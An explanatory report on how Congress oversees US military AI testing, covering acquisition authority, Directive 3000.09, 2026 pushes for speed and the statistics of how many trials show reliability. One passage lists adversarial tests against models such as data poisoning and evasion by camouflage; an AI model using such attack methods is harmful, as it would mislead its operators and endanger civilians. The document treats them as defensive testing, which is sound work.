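# Congressional oversight of military AI testing and responsibility for restraint in nuclear AI

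## Who holds which powers over military AI and nuclear weapons

The United States Congress oversees military artificial intelligence (AI) by examining how the armed forces build, test and use it, and by changing the rules or funding when lawmakers object to what they find. Most of this oversight concerns the Department of Defense ("the department" from here on), which the current administration also calls the Department of War. Military AI includes software that picks out vehicles in drone video, chat assistants for staff officers, programs that schedule maintenance, and weapons that can select and strike a target without further human action.

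Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which the government detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. American officials have promised to test new AI applications rigorously and to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. Whether anyone can hold them to those promises depends on who approves a new system, who funds it, and who can forbid it.

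### From an idea to a fielded tool

Suppose an Air Force unit wants software that finds missile launchers in drone footage. The request goes to a program office, the team that buys and manages a system, and a program manager runs the work. A portfolio acquisition executive sits above the program manager and oversees a family of programs. The Air Force gave this title to all its program executive officers on 4 July 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), they also received milestone decision authority, the power to approve a program's move from one stage to the next, except for the largest programs, those of special interest to the service's acquisition chief, and certain critical weapons under a separate manager. The launcher-finding software is small, so the portfolio executive would probably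 make those decisions.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs* lists 17 acquisition portfolios, one of which covers nuclear command, control and communications. AI for the Air Force's share of the nuclear command system would therefore go through that portfolio's office. The Army has six portfolio executives, and the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster* describes each as accountable for requirements, contracting and testing. This gives Congress one person to question when something fails, but that person is also responsible for the delivery date and so has a reason to prefer short tests.

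In the first of two rounds of testing, called developmental testing, the contractor and the program office check whether the software meets its specification. The under secretary for research and engineering approves the test strategy for the largest programs on the department's oversight list. For the others on the list, the under secretary only advises the official who makes the decision. The under secretary's staff also publish advice on test methods in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), but a guidebook is not one of the department's formal types of rule.

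In operational testing, ordinary military users operate the system under realistic conditions. Each service has an operational test agency, separate from the program office, to run these tests. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the procedure for AI. The program manager must give the agency the training data and the model's technical specifications. The agency reserves test data that the developers have not used for training, and it evaluates the whole system, including whether the operator can recognize and react to unexpected behavior.

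The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation ("the testing office") oversees this second round and reports to Congress. Programs on its oversight list must send their test documents through the review and approval steps in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), and the director must approve any departure from the AI manual. A small software program may never be placed on the list, in which case generally only officials within the service sign its operational test plan.

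The manual also leaves a large gap by excluding generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. It therefore applies to the launcher-finding software but not to a chat assistant built on a large language model. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose newest entry dates from April 2026, lists no later rule on operational testing.

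After receiving the test reports, the portfolio executive signs the decision to field the software, and a separate official signs the cybersecurity authorization to run it on military networks. An autonomous weapon also needs a review under Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, with signatures from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The service then gives the tool to commanders, who decide how to use it. The program manager's job continues after fielding because new data and software updates can change how a model behaves. The manual requires a plan stating what will trigger new testing.

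Who holds these powers changes often. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had created, by memorandum, a manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the top of the department. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the deadlines that followed two months later. The changes generally favor speed. One heading in the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 is "Reduce Test Oversight", which the department explains as fewer test managers and more testers. This could lead to more testing or less scrutiny, depending on which managers the department cuts.

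### Four kinds of commitment

A promise about AI can be made in a statute, a department directive, a committee report or a public statement. These forms differ greatly in how hard they are to undo.

Only Congress can change a statute, which it does by passing another one. The president must sign the new statute, or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. Most military policy of this kind is enacted through the defense authorization act, the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending, so a member who doesn't get a provision into this year's bill usually waits for the next.

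A directive is an internal rule, and the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can sign a new one without asking Congress. The Department of War's *DoW Instruction 5025.01* (2026) sets a timetable of 160 workdays after drafting for a new or reissued directive, or 192 if the lawyers carry out an optional early review. The timetable is 98 to 120 workdays for a substantive change to part of a directive and 51 for a cancellation, so abolishing a rule should take about a third of the time needed to replace one. Less senior officials can sign instructions and manuals, which rank below directives. The director of the testing office signed the AI testing manual, and a later director could rewrite it.

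Senior officials can shorten even these timetables. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. In August, a few weeks before the deadline, the Department of War's official public list, *DoW Issuances*, still had the January 2023 text. Officials below the secretary can also act quickly. The department's chief information officer signed guidance on 31 August that took effect eight days later, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

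The secretary can also bypass the usual coordination and set department policy through a secretarial policy memorandum. The public cannot read these memoranda on the Department of War's website, even when they are unclassified. The public list of directives has a column for related memoranda, so outsiders can sometimes learn that a memorandum exists and what its number is. Congressional staff who read only the published directive may therefore not know the current rule.

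Report language is text a committee writes to accompany its bill. In the part prepared for the Strategic Forces subcommittee, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* prints "bill language" and "directive report language" in separate sections, because only the bill can become law. Committees typically use report language to tell the department to brief them or study a question. The department usually complies, since the same committee will write next year's bill, but no court will enforce the instruction. The committee can drop or reword it in its next report without a vote of the other chamber.

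A public statement is the weakest of these because the official who made it can withdraw it at any time, and a successor is not bound by it. Members of Congress can still quote it at a hearing and ask whether it remains true.

Much of what oversight can achieve therefore comes from moving rules up this ladder. According to the committee's summary, the Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 bill would put the department's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into statute, along with testing requirements and standards for human judgment. If the bill became law, a deputy secretary could no longer change that process on their own authority.

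### What Congress can do, and which committees do it

Congress handles permission and money in separate laws. The authorization act sets policy and approves programs, and an appropriations act supplies the cash.

A funding restriction falls between the two. It withholds money until the department does something Congress has asked for. For example, under a provision in the House Armed Services Committee print, a designated official would have to certify each year that the budget request fully funds the military's satellite navigation receivers and ground controls. Without that certification, the secretary of a military department could spend no more than 90 percent of that year's travel money. The sum is trivial next to a defense budget above a trillion dollars, but the restriction affects the office of a person who can fix the problem.

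| Tool | What it does | Example or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Sets policy, creates offices and programs, approves spending levels | The Senate Armed Services Committee bill would permit a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems |
| Appropriation | Provides the money | The department may not spend what Congress has not appropriated |
| Funding restriction | Bars a use of money, or withholds it until officials meet a condition | The 90 percent cap on travel spending |
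| Required report | Obliges the department to supply information by a date | The House Armed Services Committee print would turn a two-yearly report on nuclear forces and their command system into a four-yearly one |
| Hearing | Puts officials under questioning, in public or behind closed doors | Witnesses can keep classified answers for a closed session |
| Subpoena | Compels testimony or documents | The president may claim executive privilege, and a court fight can take years |
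| Confirmation | Lets the Senate accept or reject senior nominees, including the director of the testing office | The House has no vote |

Members can also question the department informally. A week after the order to rewrite Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a rapid update. He asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). Any member can send such a letter without a chairman's permission, but the secretary has no legal duty to give a useful answer.

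Three pairs of committees do most of the congressional oversight. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the authorization act, and each has a Strategic Forces subcommittee for nuclear weapons. The Senate committee also examines nominees for the Defense Department's senior posts. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees write the spending bills. Their defense subcommittees fund the military, while their energy and water subcommittees fund nuclear warheads, which belong to the Department of Energy. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence oversee the intelligence agencies, several of which are part of the Defense Department, and have access to classified programs that most members of Congress never see. If the launcher-finding software drew on satellite intelligence, all three pairs could have grounds to review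 it, and each might assume that another was doing so.

### How a US nuclear order works

The president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, a power known as sole authority. *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the sequence that would follow signs of an attack.

1. **Warning.** Sensors and communications systems pick up an attack or an anomalous event, and the information goes to the president.
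2. **Conference.** The president joins an emergency call with senior advisers, among them the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The advisers assess the possible attack and explain the options. The president may consult allies if the situation permits.
3. **Decision.** The president chooses whether to respond and how. A military aide who stays close by carries a case, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. Given time, the president can instead ask US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, to prepare an alternative.
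4. **Authentication.** The president proves his identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes unique to him, reportedly printed on a card that he always carries.
5. **Transmission.** The launch order goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command.
6. **Execution.** Strategic Command prepares and launches the weapons that the chosen option requires.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 systems behind these steps. They are on the ground, in the air and in space, and are spread across the services and commands.

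In the worst case, the president would have little time to decide whether to launch. A missile from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that, after the mechanical steps, the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the warning and decide. But the president does not have to fire within that window. Submarines at sea could survive a first strike, and bombers can leave their bases early, so a later response remains possible. The time limit matters even less if the United States strikes first, which it has never ruled out, because the president can then begin the sequence with no incoming missile.

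None of the president's advisers can veto a launch. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman is in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Officers are required to obey only lawful orders, and the law of armed conflict applies to nuclear weapons as it does to other weapons. But the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

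The president's sole authority to order nuclear use rests on the clause in Article II of the Constitution that makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces. The Congressional Research Service treats that authority as inherent in the role. Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, raise and support armies, maintain a navy, and make rules governing both. It also forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation and limits army appropriations to two years. Congress clearly can decide what nuclear forces exist and what equipment they use, but how far it can restrict the president's orders to those forces is disputed, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

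## Establishing what the military has promised about testing

The US government made its main promises about testing military AI in four documents between 2020 and 2024, and two orders in 2026 put some of those promises in doubt. All of these are executive policy, so officials can change them without Congress.

Loose descriptions can make a military promise sound stronger than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Having a human in the loop means that a step cannot go ahead unless a person acts, which the directive does not require. It permits weapons that choose and attack targets with no further human input once someone has switched them on.

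### The pledges of 2020 to 2024

On 21 February 2020 the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles for AI by memorandum. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) reprints them: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" makes personnel answerable for the AI they develop and use. "Equitable" commits the Department of Defense to reducing unintended bias, and "traceable" requires methods and data that the relevant staff can understand and audit.

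"Reliable" and "governable" are the terms most directly relevant to testing. To be reliable, an AI capability must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. To be governable, the capability must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department must be able to shut it down if it behaves in unintended ways after deployment.

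Neither principle sets an error rate or an amount of testing. "Reliable" is also much easier to apply to some tools than to others. Software that finds missile launchers in drone video has a defined use, so testers can count the launchers it misses and the trucks it mislabels. It is hard to say what the "defined use" of a chat assistant would be, since the same assistant might summarize a supply report and help plan a strike. The department offers such assistants to its 3 million personnel through a platform called GenAI.mil, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

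In January 2023 the department reissued Directive 3000.09, which applies the principles to weapons. The United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy that year. Governments that endorse it commit to testing military AI rigorously throughout its life. This commitment is not legally binding, and each government judges its own compliance.

The most specific pledge is the Department of Defense's December 2024 manual on operational testing, which requires program managers and test agencies to take particular steps. Its exclusions mean it does not cover the chat assistants. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) addresses the difficulty of testing systems with little or no human involvement, but only offers advice.

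### Which weapons Directive 3000.09 covers

The directive regulates autonomous weapons without banning any. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text to reporters, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and called it "not a major policy change", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous one engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile aimed at one formation of tanks is semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a general type of target does not count as an operator's selection. Some autonomous weapons are also "operator-supervised", meaning a person can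 stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The directive covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they are lethal. It exempts:

- cyber capabilities
- unarmed vehicles and aircraft
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- unguided munitions, and those an operator steers by hand
- autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Horowitz defended the cyber exemption by saying that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

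The last item on the list matters most for the AI now in use. The launcher-finding software, like a program that recommends targets to planners, would probably fall outside the directive unless the department treated it as part of a weapon. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the department had used many such decision support tools to plan strikes in the war in Iran. CSIS argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets is itself a weapon system and that the definition should include it. A House committee has proposed extending the directive to such tools.

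### What testing the directive demands

The Department of Defense's directive requires testing of all the weapons it covers, including those from small programs, regardless of how the department buys them or whether they are on the testing office's oversight list.

The service that owns the weapon must verify and validate its hardware and software, and put it through realistic developmental and operational testing. This includes repeated cybersecurity tests and an analysis of unanticipated behavior. For a weapon with AI, testers must also confirm that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. If the software changes after the first round of operational testing, the service must check that critical safety features still work. The testing office can demand further tests of any new way the system operates.

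All this has to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get more input from the operator.

The directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. It requires the services to "minimize" failures, which its glossary defines as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. That definition is reasonable, because the only way to rule out unintended attacks entirely would be a weapon that never fires. But two honest officials could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the weapon passed. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so any numbers would have to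 come from that office.

The directive's best-known phrase has the same weakness. Weapons must be designed to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this standard still lacks a clear definition.

### Who reviews a weapon, and how a waiver works

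Senior officials review many autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve the weapon. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that a test plan exists and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

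Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. At this stage the officials need test results instead of plans. They must also verify that operators have adequate training, that someone will monitor the weapon for changes that could cause failures, and that the legal review is complete.

This senior review is separate from the legal review and from testing. According to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), lawyers ask whether anyone could lawfully use the weapon, testers establish what it can do, and the senior officials decide whether it satisfies policy. A lawful, well-tested weapon can therefore still fail the senior review.

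Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review, though they still need testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking incoming objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a substantial difference.

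The service or agency that owns the weapon submits it for review. A working group of officials from across the department can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when asked. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must ensure that the department's acquisition rules require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt. A congressional investigator could use those records to identify weapons that the senior officials never reviewed.

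The directive leaves another gap because it defines fielding as putting a weapon into operational use, as opposed to "testing, exercises, or experiments". A unit could presumably run a long experiment with a new autonomous weapon before anyone had to seek approval to field it.

In cases of urgent military need, the department can also waive the senior review.

1. Any one of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman asks the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver.
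2. The deputy secretary decides alone.
3. If the deputy secretary agrees, the weapon can go ahead without the approvals.

The directive does not define urgent military need or specify when a waiver expires. It also does not require a review afterwards or notice to Congress, although a separate law requires reports on waivers.

The waiver formally applies only to the senior review, and the service must still test the weapon. But officials outside the service use that review to confirm that the testing took place. If the weapon is not on the testing office's list, a waiver could leave the service as the only judge of its own tests.

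### The push for speed in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a new AI strategy in a six-page memorandum. The Department of War (2026) adopts the motto "speed wins" and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

The strategy also calls for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, test and evaluation, contracting and hiring. This could mean removing whatever delays testing, such as a shortage of test ranges, or it could mean that testing is itself a blocker. The second reading better fits the end of the sentence, which refers to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Hegseth repeated the list in a speech that month without clarifying which meaning he intended. He promised that "we are blowing up these barriers",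 according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. It meets monthly under the under secretary for research and engineering. The under secretary also oversees developmental testing and approves autonomous weapons before development, so one official is now responsible both for the tests and for removing obstacles to speed.

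A statute requires operational testing for the largest weapons programs, and the board cannot waive it. It is less clear whether the board could waive Directive 3000.09 or the testing manual. Under the directive, only the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, and under the manual, the director of the testing office can approve departures from it. But the strategy lists no exceptions to the board's authority, and it comes from the secretary, who outranks both officials. Congress could ask the department which requirements the board has waived so far.

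Wood and Hamilton point out that testing an updated model can take longer than its maker needs to produce the next version. If the department keeps to its 30-day target, it will probably have to shorten some tests or finish them after the model is in use. The strategy orders officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much personnel use it and what it does for the mission, but it does not require them to count failures or unfinished tests.

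Another instruction requires new AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", which affects promises that companies had obtained from the department. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its AI in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The department then took coercive actions against the company that the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented. Contract terms like these had given someone outside the department a reason to object if the department used a model in ways the company thought unsafe.

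The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, puts more weight on testing. It calls for rigorous "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across the national security agencies. AI must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. This is close to the old principle of governability. The memorandum gave the defense secretary and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods for review, but officials need to publish them only "where appropriate".

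Still, the memorandum's first aim is faster adoption. It rescinded the previous administration's national security memorandum on AI and the guidance issued under it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil liberties group EPIC, says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

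Most of the older pledges seem to remain in place so far. The strategy and the memorandum neither mention nor cancel the five ethical principles, but the strategy orders the department's chief AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. A new version of Directive 3000.09 was due by 3 September, but Wood and Hamilton were still treating the 2023 text as current on 23 September. The previous administration's memorandum is the only document concerning testing that has been cancelled outright.

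Orders to move faster have continued. In November Hegseth issued a memo on how the department approves buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones, a process it considers too slow (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons are already exempt from the senior review because they are supervised and defend bases against incoming drones. Their remaining safeguards are the tests and the legal review.

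The planners of the Autonomous Warfare Command set out their own deadlines on 30 November. The milestones Vincent lists cover career fields, buying authority and the choice of a commander, but not testing. The planners noted that if Congress does not pass the legislation they want, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

### Grading the pledges

Five questions help to show how much a pledge is worth.

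1. **What does it cover?** A strict rule is no help if the system in question falls outside it.
2. **Who is bound?** A named official can answer for a failure at a hearing, while "the department" cannot.
3. **What counts as compliance?** An inspector can check whether a signature exists. It is much harder to check whether confidence was sufficient.
4. **Who can waive it?** The pledge is weaker if the person who can waive it also wants the system soon.
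5. **Who outside the department would learn of a breach?** If nobody would, the first four answers may never matter.

In the table, "fair" means that the pledge binds identifiable officials to steps an inspector could check. None of the six pledges is rated "strong", which would also require any waiver to have approval from outside the executive branch and outsiders to have a reliable way to learn of a breach.

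| Pledge | Covers | Binds | Compliance | Waiver or change | Outsiders who would learn of a breach | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles (2020) | All the department's AI | Personnel in general | Testing within defined uses, with no threshold | The secretary | None routinely | Weak |
| Directive 3000.09: testing | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, except cyber | Services and defense agencies | Named kinds of test, but only "sufficient confidence" | No waiver clause; the secretary or deputy can rewrite it | Congress, if the testing office reports on the weapon | Fair |
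| Directive 3000.09: senior review | Autonomous weapons outside the exempt groups | Three under secretaries and the vice chairman | Signed approvals at two stages | The deputy secretary, for urgent need | Congress, through reports on waivers | Fair |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Military AI of endorsing states | Governments, politically | Each government judges itself | Any endorsing government | None routinely | Weak |
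| AI testing manual (2024) | AI-enabled and autonomous systems, except generative AI and reinforcement learning | Program managers and test agencies | Specific steps, such as reserving test data | Director of the testing office | Congress, if the testing office reports on the system | Fair |
| Presidential memorandum (2026) | AI in all national security agencies | Agency heads | Depends on later guidance, possibly classified | The president | None routinely | Weak |

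The strategy of January 2026 is not in the table because it makes no promise about testing.

The grades don't reflect some differences. The manual has the most checkable steps, but none of them apply to a chat assistant. The senior review has the clearest test of compliance, since the officials either signed or did not, but the department has kept the results secret. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review in the seven years since the original directive created it. When the group asked about this in January 2023, a department official would not comment on individual weapons. Perhaps no weapon had needed a review, or some had passed one in secret, but an outsider couldn't tell which.

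A pledge to test can also weaken without any change to its text. The manual and much of the directive depend on the testing office to check the services' work, and this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. That would leave fewer people to notice when a service broke the pledge.

### Whether a revocable promise is enough

The department argues mainly that these rules should remain policy because the technology changes faster than Congress can legislate. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told GovCIO Media that "speed defines victory in the AI era". A model in the field may need retraining on data from the current war, and a test procedure written into law one year might be useless the next. The department can also tighten policy quickly, as it did in the 2023 directive, which added the ethical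 principles and new duties for testing AI without a bill. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who favors legislation on AI targeting tools, worries in Air & Space Forces Magazine that lawmakers would be slow to loosen restrictions once the tools improved.

This is a good argument for flexible test methods. It is a much weaker argument for making the duty to test or the duty to report a waiver flexible, because those duties don't become obsolete when a new model comes out.

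Wood and Hamilton accept that reviews are too slow but doubt that cutting rules will solve the problem. Small changes to a model's training data can alter its behavior in ways that are hard to interpret, and reducing paperwork doesn't change that. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies so that review runs alongside development instead of starting at the end. This could well save time, since problems discovered late force costly rework. But companies would decide whether to take the advice, so the proposal would speed up compliance without making the military's promise about testing harder to revoke.

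Critics think the present arrangement gives weak assurance, however well the department drafts it. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons and asked for more openness about which weapons had undergone review. Gallego asked Hegseth whether the department had assessed a more military risk. An enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, in the hope that the ally would then close its bases or airspace to American forces.

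The critics' central point is that the people who can waive or rewrite the rules are also under pressure to field weapons quickly, and that this pressure is greatest in a war, when a badly tested weapon would also do the most harm. The events of 2026 give this argument considerable support. In about five months, without any vote by Congress, the secretary ordered a review of all existing AI guidance, a new board gained the power to waive non-statutory requirements, and the president ordered a rewrite of the main directive on a 90-day deadline.

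The directive's testing rules were apparently still in place in late September, and the president's memorandum repeats the demand for testing. The department has not abandoned its promises, but it has kept the power to do so, and outsiders might not find out until after a weapon had failed. A law could require the department to test and to disclose waivers while letting it choose the testing methods.

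## Judging whether an AI system has been tested well enough

Directive 3000.09 requires "sufficient confidence" in a weapon without giving a number, so overseers have to judge the evidence themselves. A usable test result includes the task, the conditions of use, the failure rate, and how confident the testers are in that rate, none of which can be learned from a statement like "The system performed well in testing."

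Incomplete testing is common, even for military equipment with no AI in it. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the testing office (DOT&E) rates the testing of 26 systems of all kinds. It rates 16 as adequate, 6 as partly adequate and 4 as inadequate, so about four in ten were not fully adequate. The reasons included fielding before any operational testing, test versions that differed from the fielded ones, and too little data.

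### The procedure, step by step

The steps below follow the Department of Defense's AI testing manual, with the launcher-finding software as the example.

**A test plan needs to define the task and the conditions of use.** To be testable, a task such as "find missile launchers in drone video" must specify the launcher types, camera, altitude, terrain, weather and ways an enemy might hide a launcher. Programs commonly leave out conditions that the unit will face. DOT&E often approves test documents with caveats, and its examples of missing conditions include arctic and tropical environments. An overseer would look for these details in the test and evaluation master plan, or in the test strategy used in its place. Both are covered by the Department of Defense manual *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024).

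**Officials should set pass marks before testing.** If they choose the passing score after seeing the results, almost any system can pass. They also need to choose the right measure. If one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher, software that never flags anything is 99.9 percent accurate. The AI testing manual therefore also calls for precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and recall, the share of real launchers that the software finds. A common failure is to name these measures in the master plan without giving minimum values. The program's requirements document should list those values, dated before the first test.

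The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on the training set and tune it on the validation set. They share the test set with the testers, but they never see the independent test set. The usual failure is leakage, as when frames from one drone flight end up in both the training set and the independent set, so that the model is tested on images much like those it was trained on. Reviewers can check for leakage in the data card, a short document that should show where a dataset came from and how people labeled it.

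Testers run the model alone on the independent data, including odd and corrupted inputs. A good average score can hide poor performance in one condition, such as video shot at night, so the model card, which describes a model's scores, intended uses and limits, should break the results down by condition.

**Testing should cover the full system.** The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that good scores for a component may not carry over to real operations. Engineers may have to compress a model to run on a drone's small computer, which can change the model's behavior. The common failure is to test one version and field another. The operational test plan should record the versions of the model and data so that an overseer can compare them with those in service.

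**AI systems should be tested with real operators.** Programs often ask operators whether they like a tool without measuring whether they catch its mistakes. The master plan must contain a strategy for evaluating the human and machine together, and the operational test report should give the results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has urged the department to revise its test policies to require continuing input from users. This was among 13 recommendations, and the department fully agreed with seven, according to GAO.

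The manual calls for testers to attack the system. This includes data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, evasion, such as painting or covering a launcher so that the software misses it, and attempts to draw information out of the model. A frequent weakness of these tests is that some networks are off limits to the attackers. These limits should appear in the live-fire test report, which covers cyberattack as well as physical damage. Members could also ask to see a report on testing whether AI systems can survive attack, which the testing office completed for the Senate Armed Services Committee in fiscal 2025.

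The software should be monitored once it is fielded, because an enemy will change its camouflage and the software may get worse without anyone noticing. Monitoring typically fails because nobody compares the software's alerts with what was really there. The system monitoring plan should name who does this and how often. According to the manual, testers should also support automatic warnings and a way to return to an earlier version.

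**A system should be retested after each update.** Program staff are tempted to call an update minor and skip the tests. An overseer can check for this by comparing the update log with the retesting triggers in the program's sustainment plan. Updates can now come quickly. The Navy cut the time needed to update underwater target-recognition models from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*.

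### How many trials are enough

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that it passes all *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a record by setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p*. The answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 percent.

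Running the calculation in reverse gives the number of trials a program needs. A single failure raises that number by more than half.

| Reliability to show at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

If a witness says that a system "worked every time" in 20 demonstrations, those results rule out only failure rates above about 14 percent. Whether 99 percent reliability is good enough depends on the use. In a campaign of 5,000 strikes, a 1 percent error rate means about 50 errors.

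Computers can score thousands of recorded video clips cheaply, but missiles are too expensive to fire 2,995 of them in a test. The military has always fielded such weapons after far fewer shots, and engineers fill the gap with simulation and their knowledge of how motors and fuses fail. This is reasonable when the physics is well understood, but less convincing for a neural network, whose mistakes often can't be explained this way. Simulations also need to be checked against live results. The testing office rejected one test plan and one master plan in fiscal 2025, and in both cases the program had not set aside enough resources for that checking.

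### When the calculation stops working

The formula assumes that test conditions match those of real use. Suppose the launcher-finding software passes all 299 daytime trials, but a fifth of its missions will be at night. The results support an upper limit of 1 percent on the daytime failure rate but no limit on the night rate. The test results would be the same even if the software failed on every night mission, which would make the overall failure rate up to 20.8 percent.

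The trials must also be independent. Video frames from one flight share the same weather, terrain and camera, so 300 frames from ten flights count as fewer than 300 independent trials. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *r* is how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 to 1. With 30 frames per flight and an *r* of 0.5, the 300 frames provide as much information as about 19 independent trials. The lowest failure rate that testers can rule out then rises from 1 percent to about 14 percent.

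Once a model is updated, the old trials are no longer tests of the system in use. The manual notes that training on the same data several times can produce different models, so even repeating the original training produces an untested model. Old results still have some value, but only if testers can show that the new version behaves similarly. A program that updates its model monthly and requires 299 new trials each time needs almost 3,600 a year, which is easy with recorded video but very hard with live crews.

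### Why language models are harder to test

A chat assistant has no single defined use, so testers can't list all the conditions it will be used in, and a low error rate in one use doesn't rule out a high one in another. The practical solution is to test specific uses and block the others, although that gives up much of the appeal of a general assistant.

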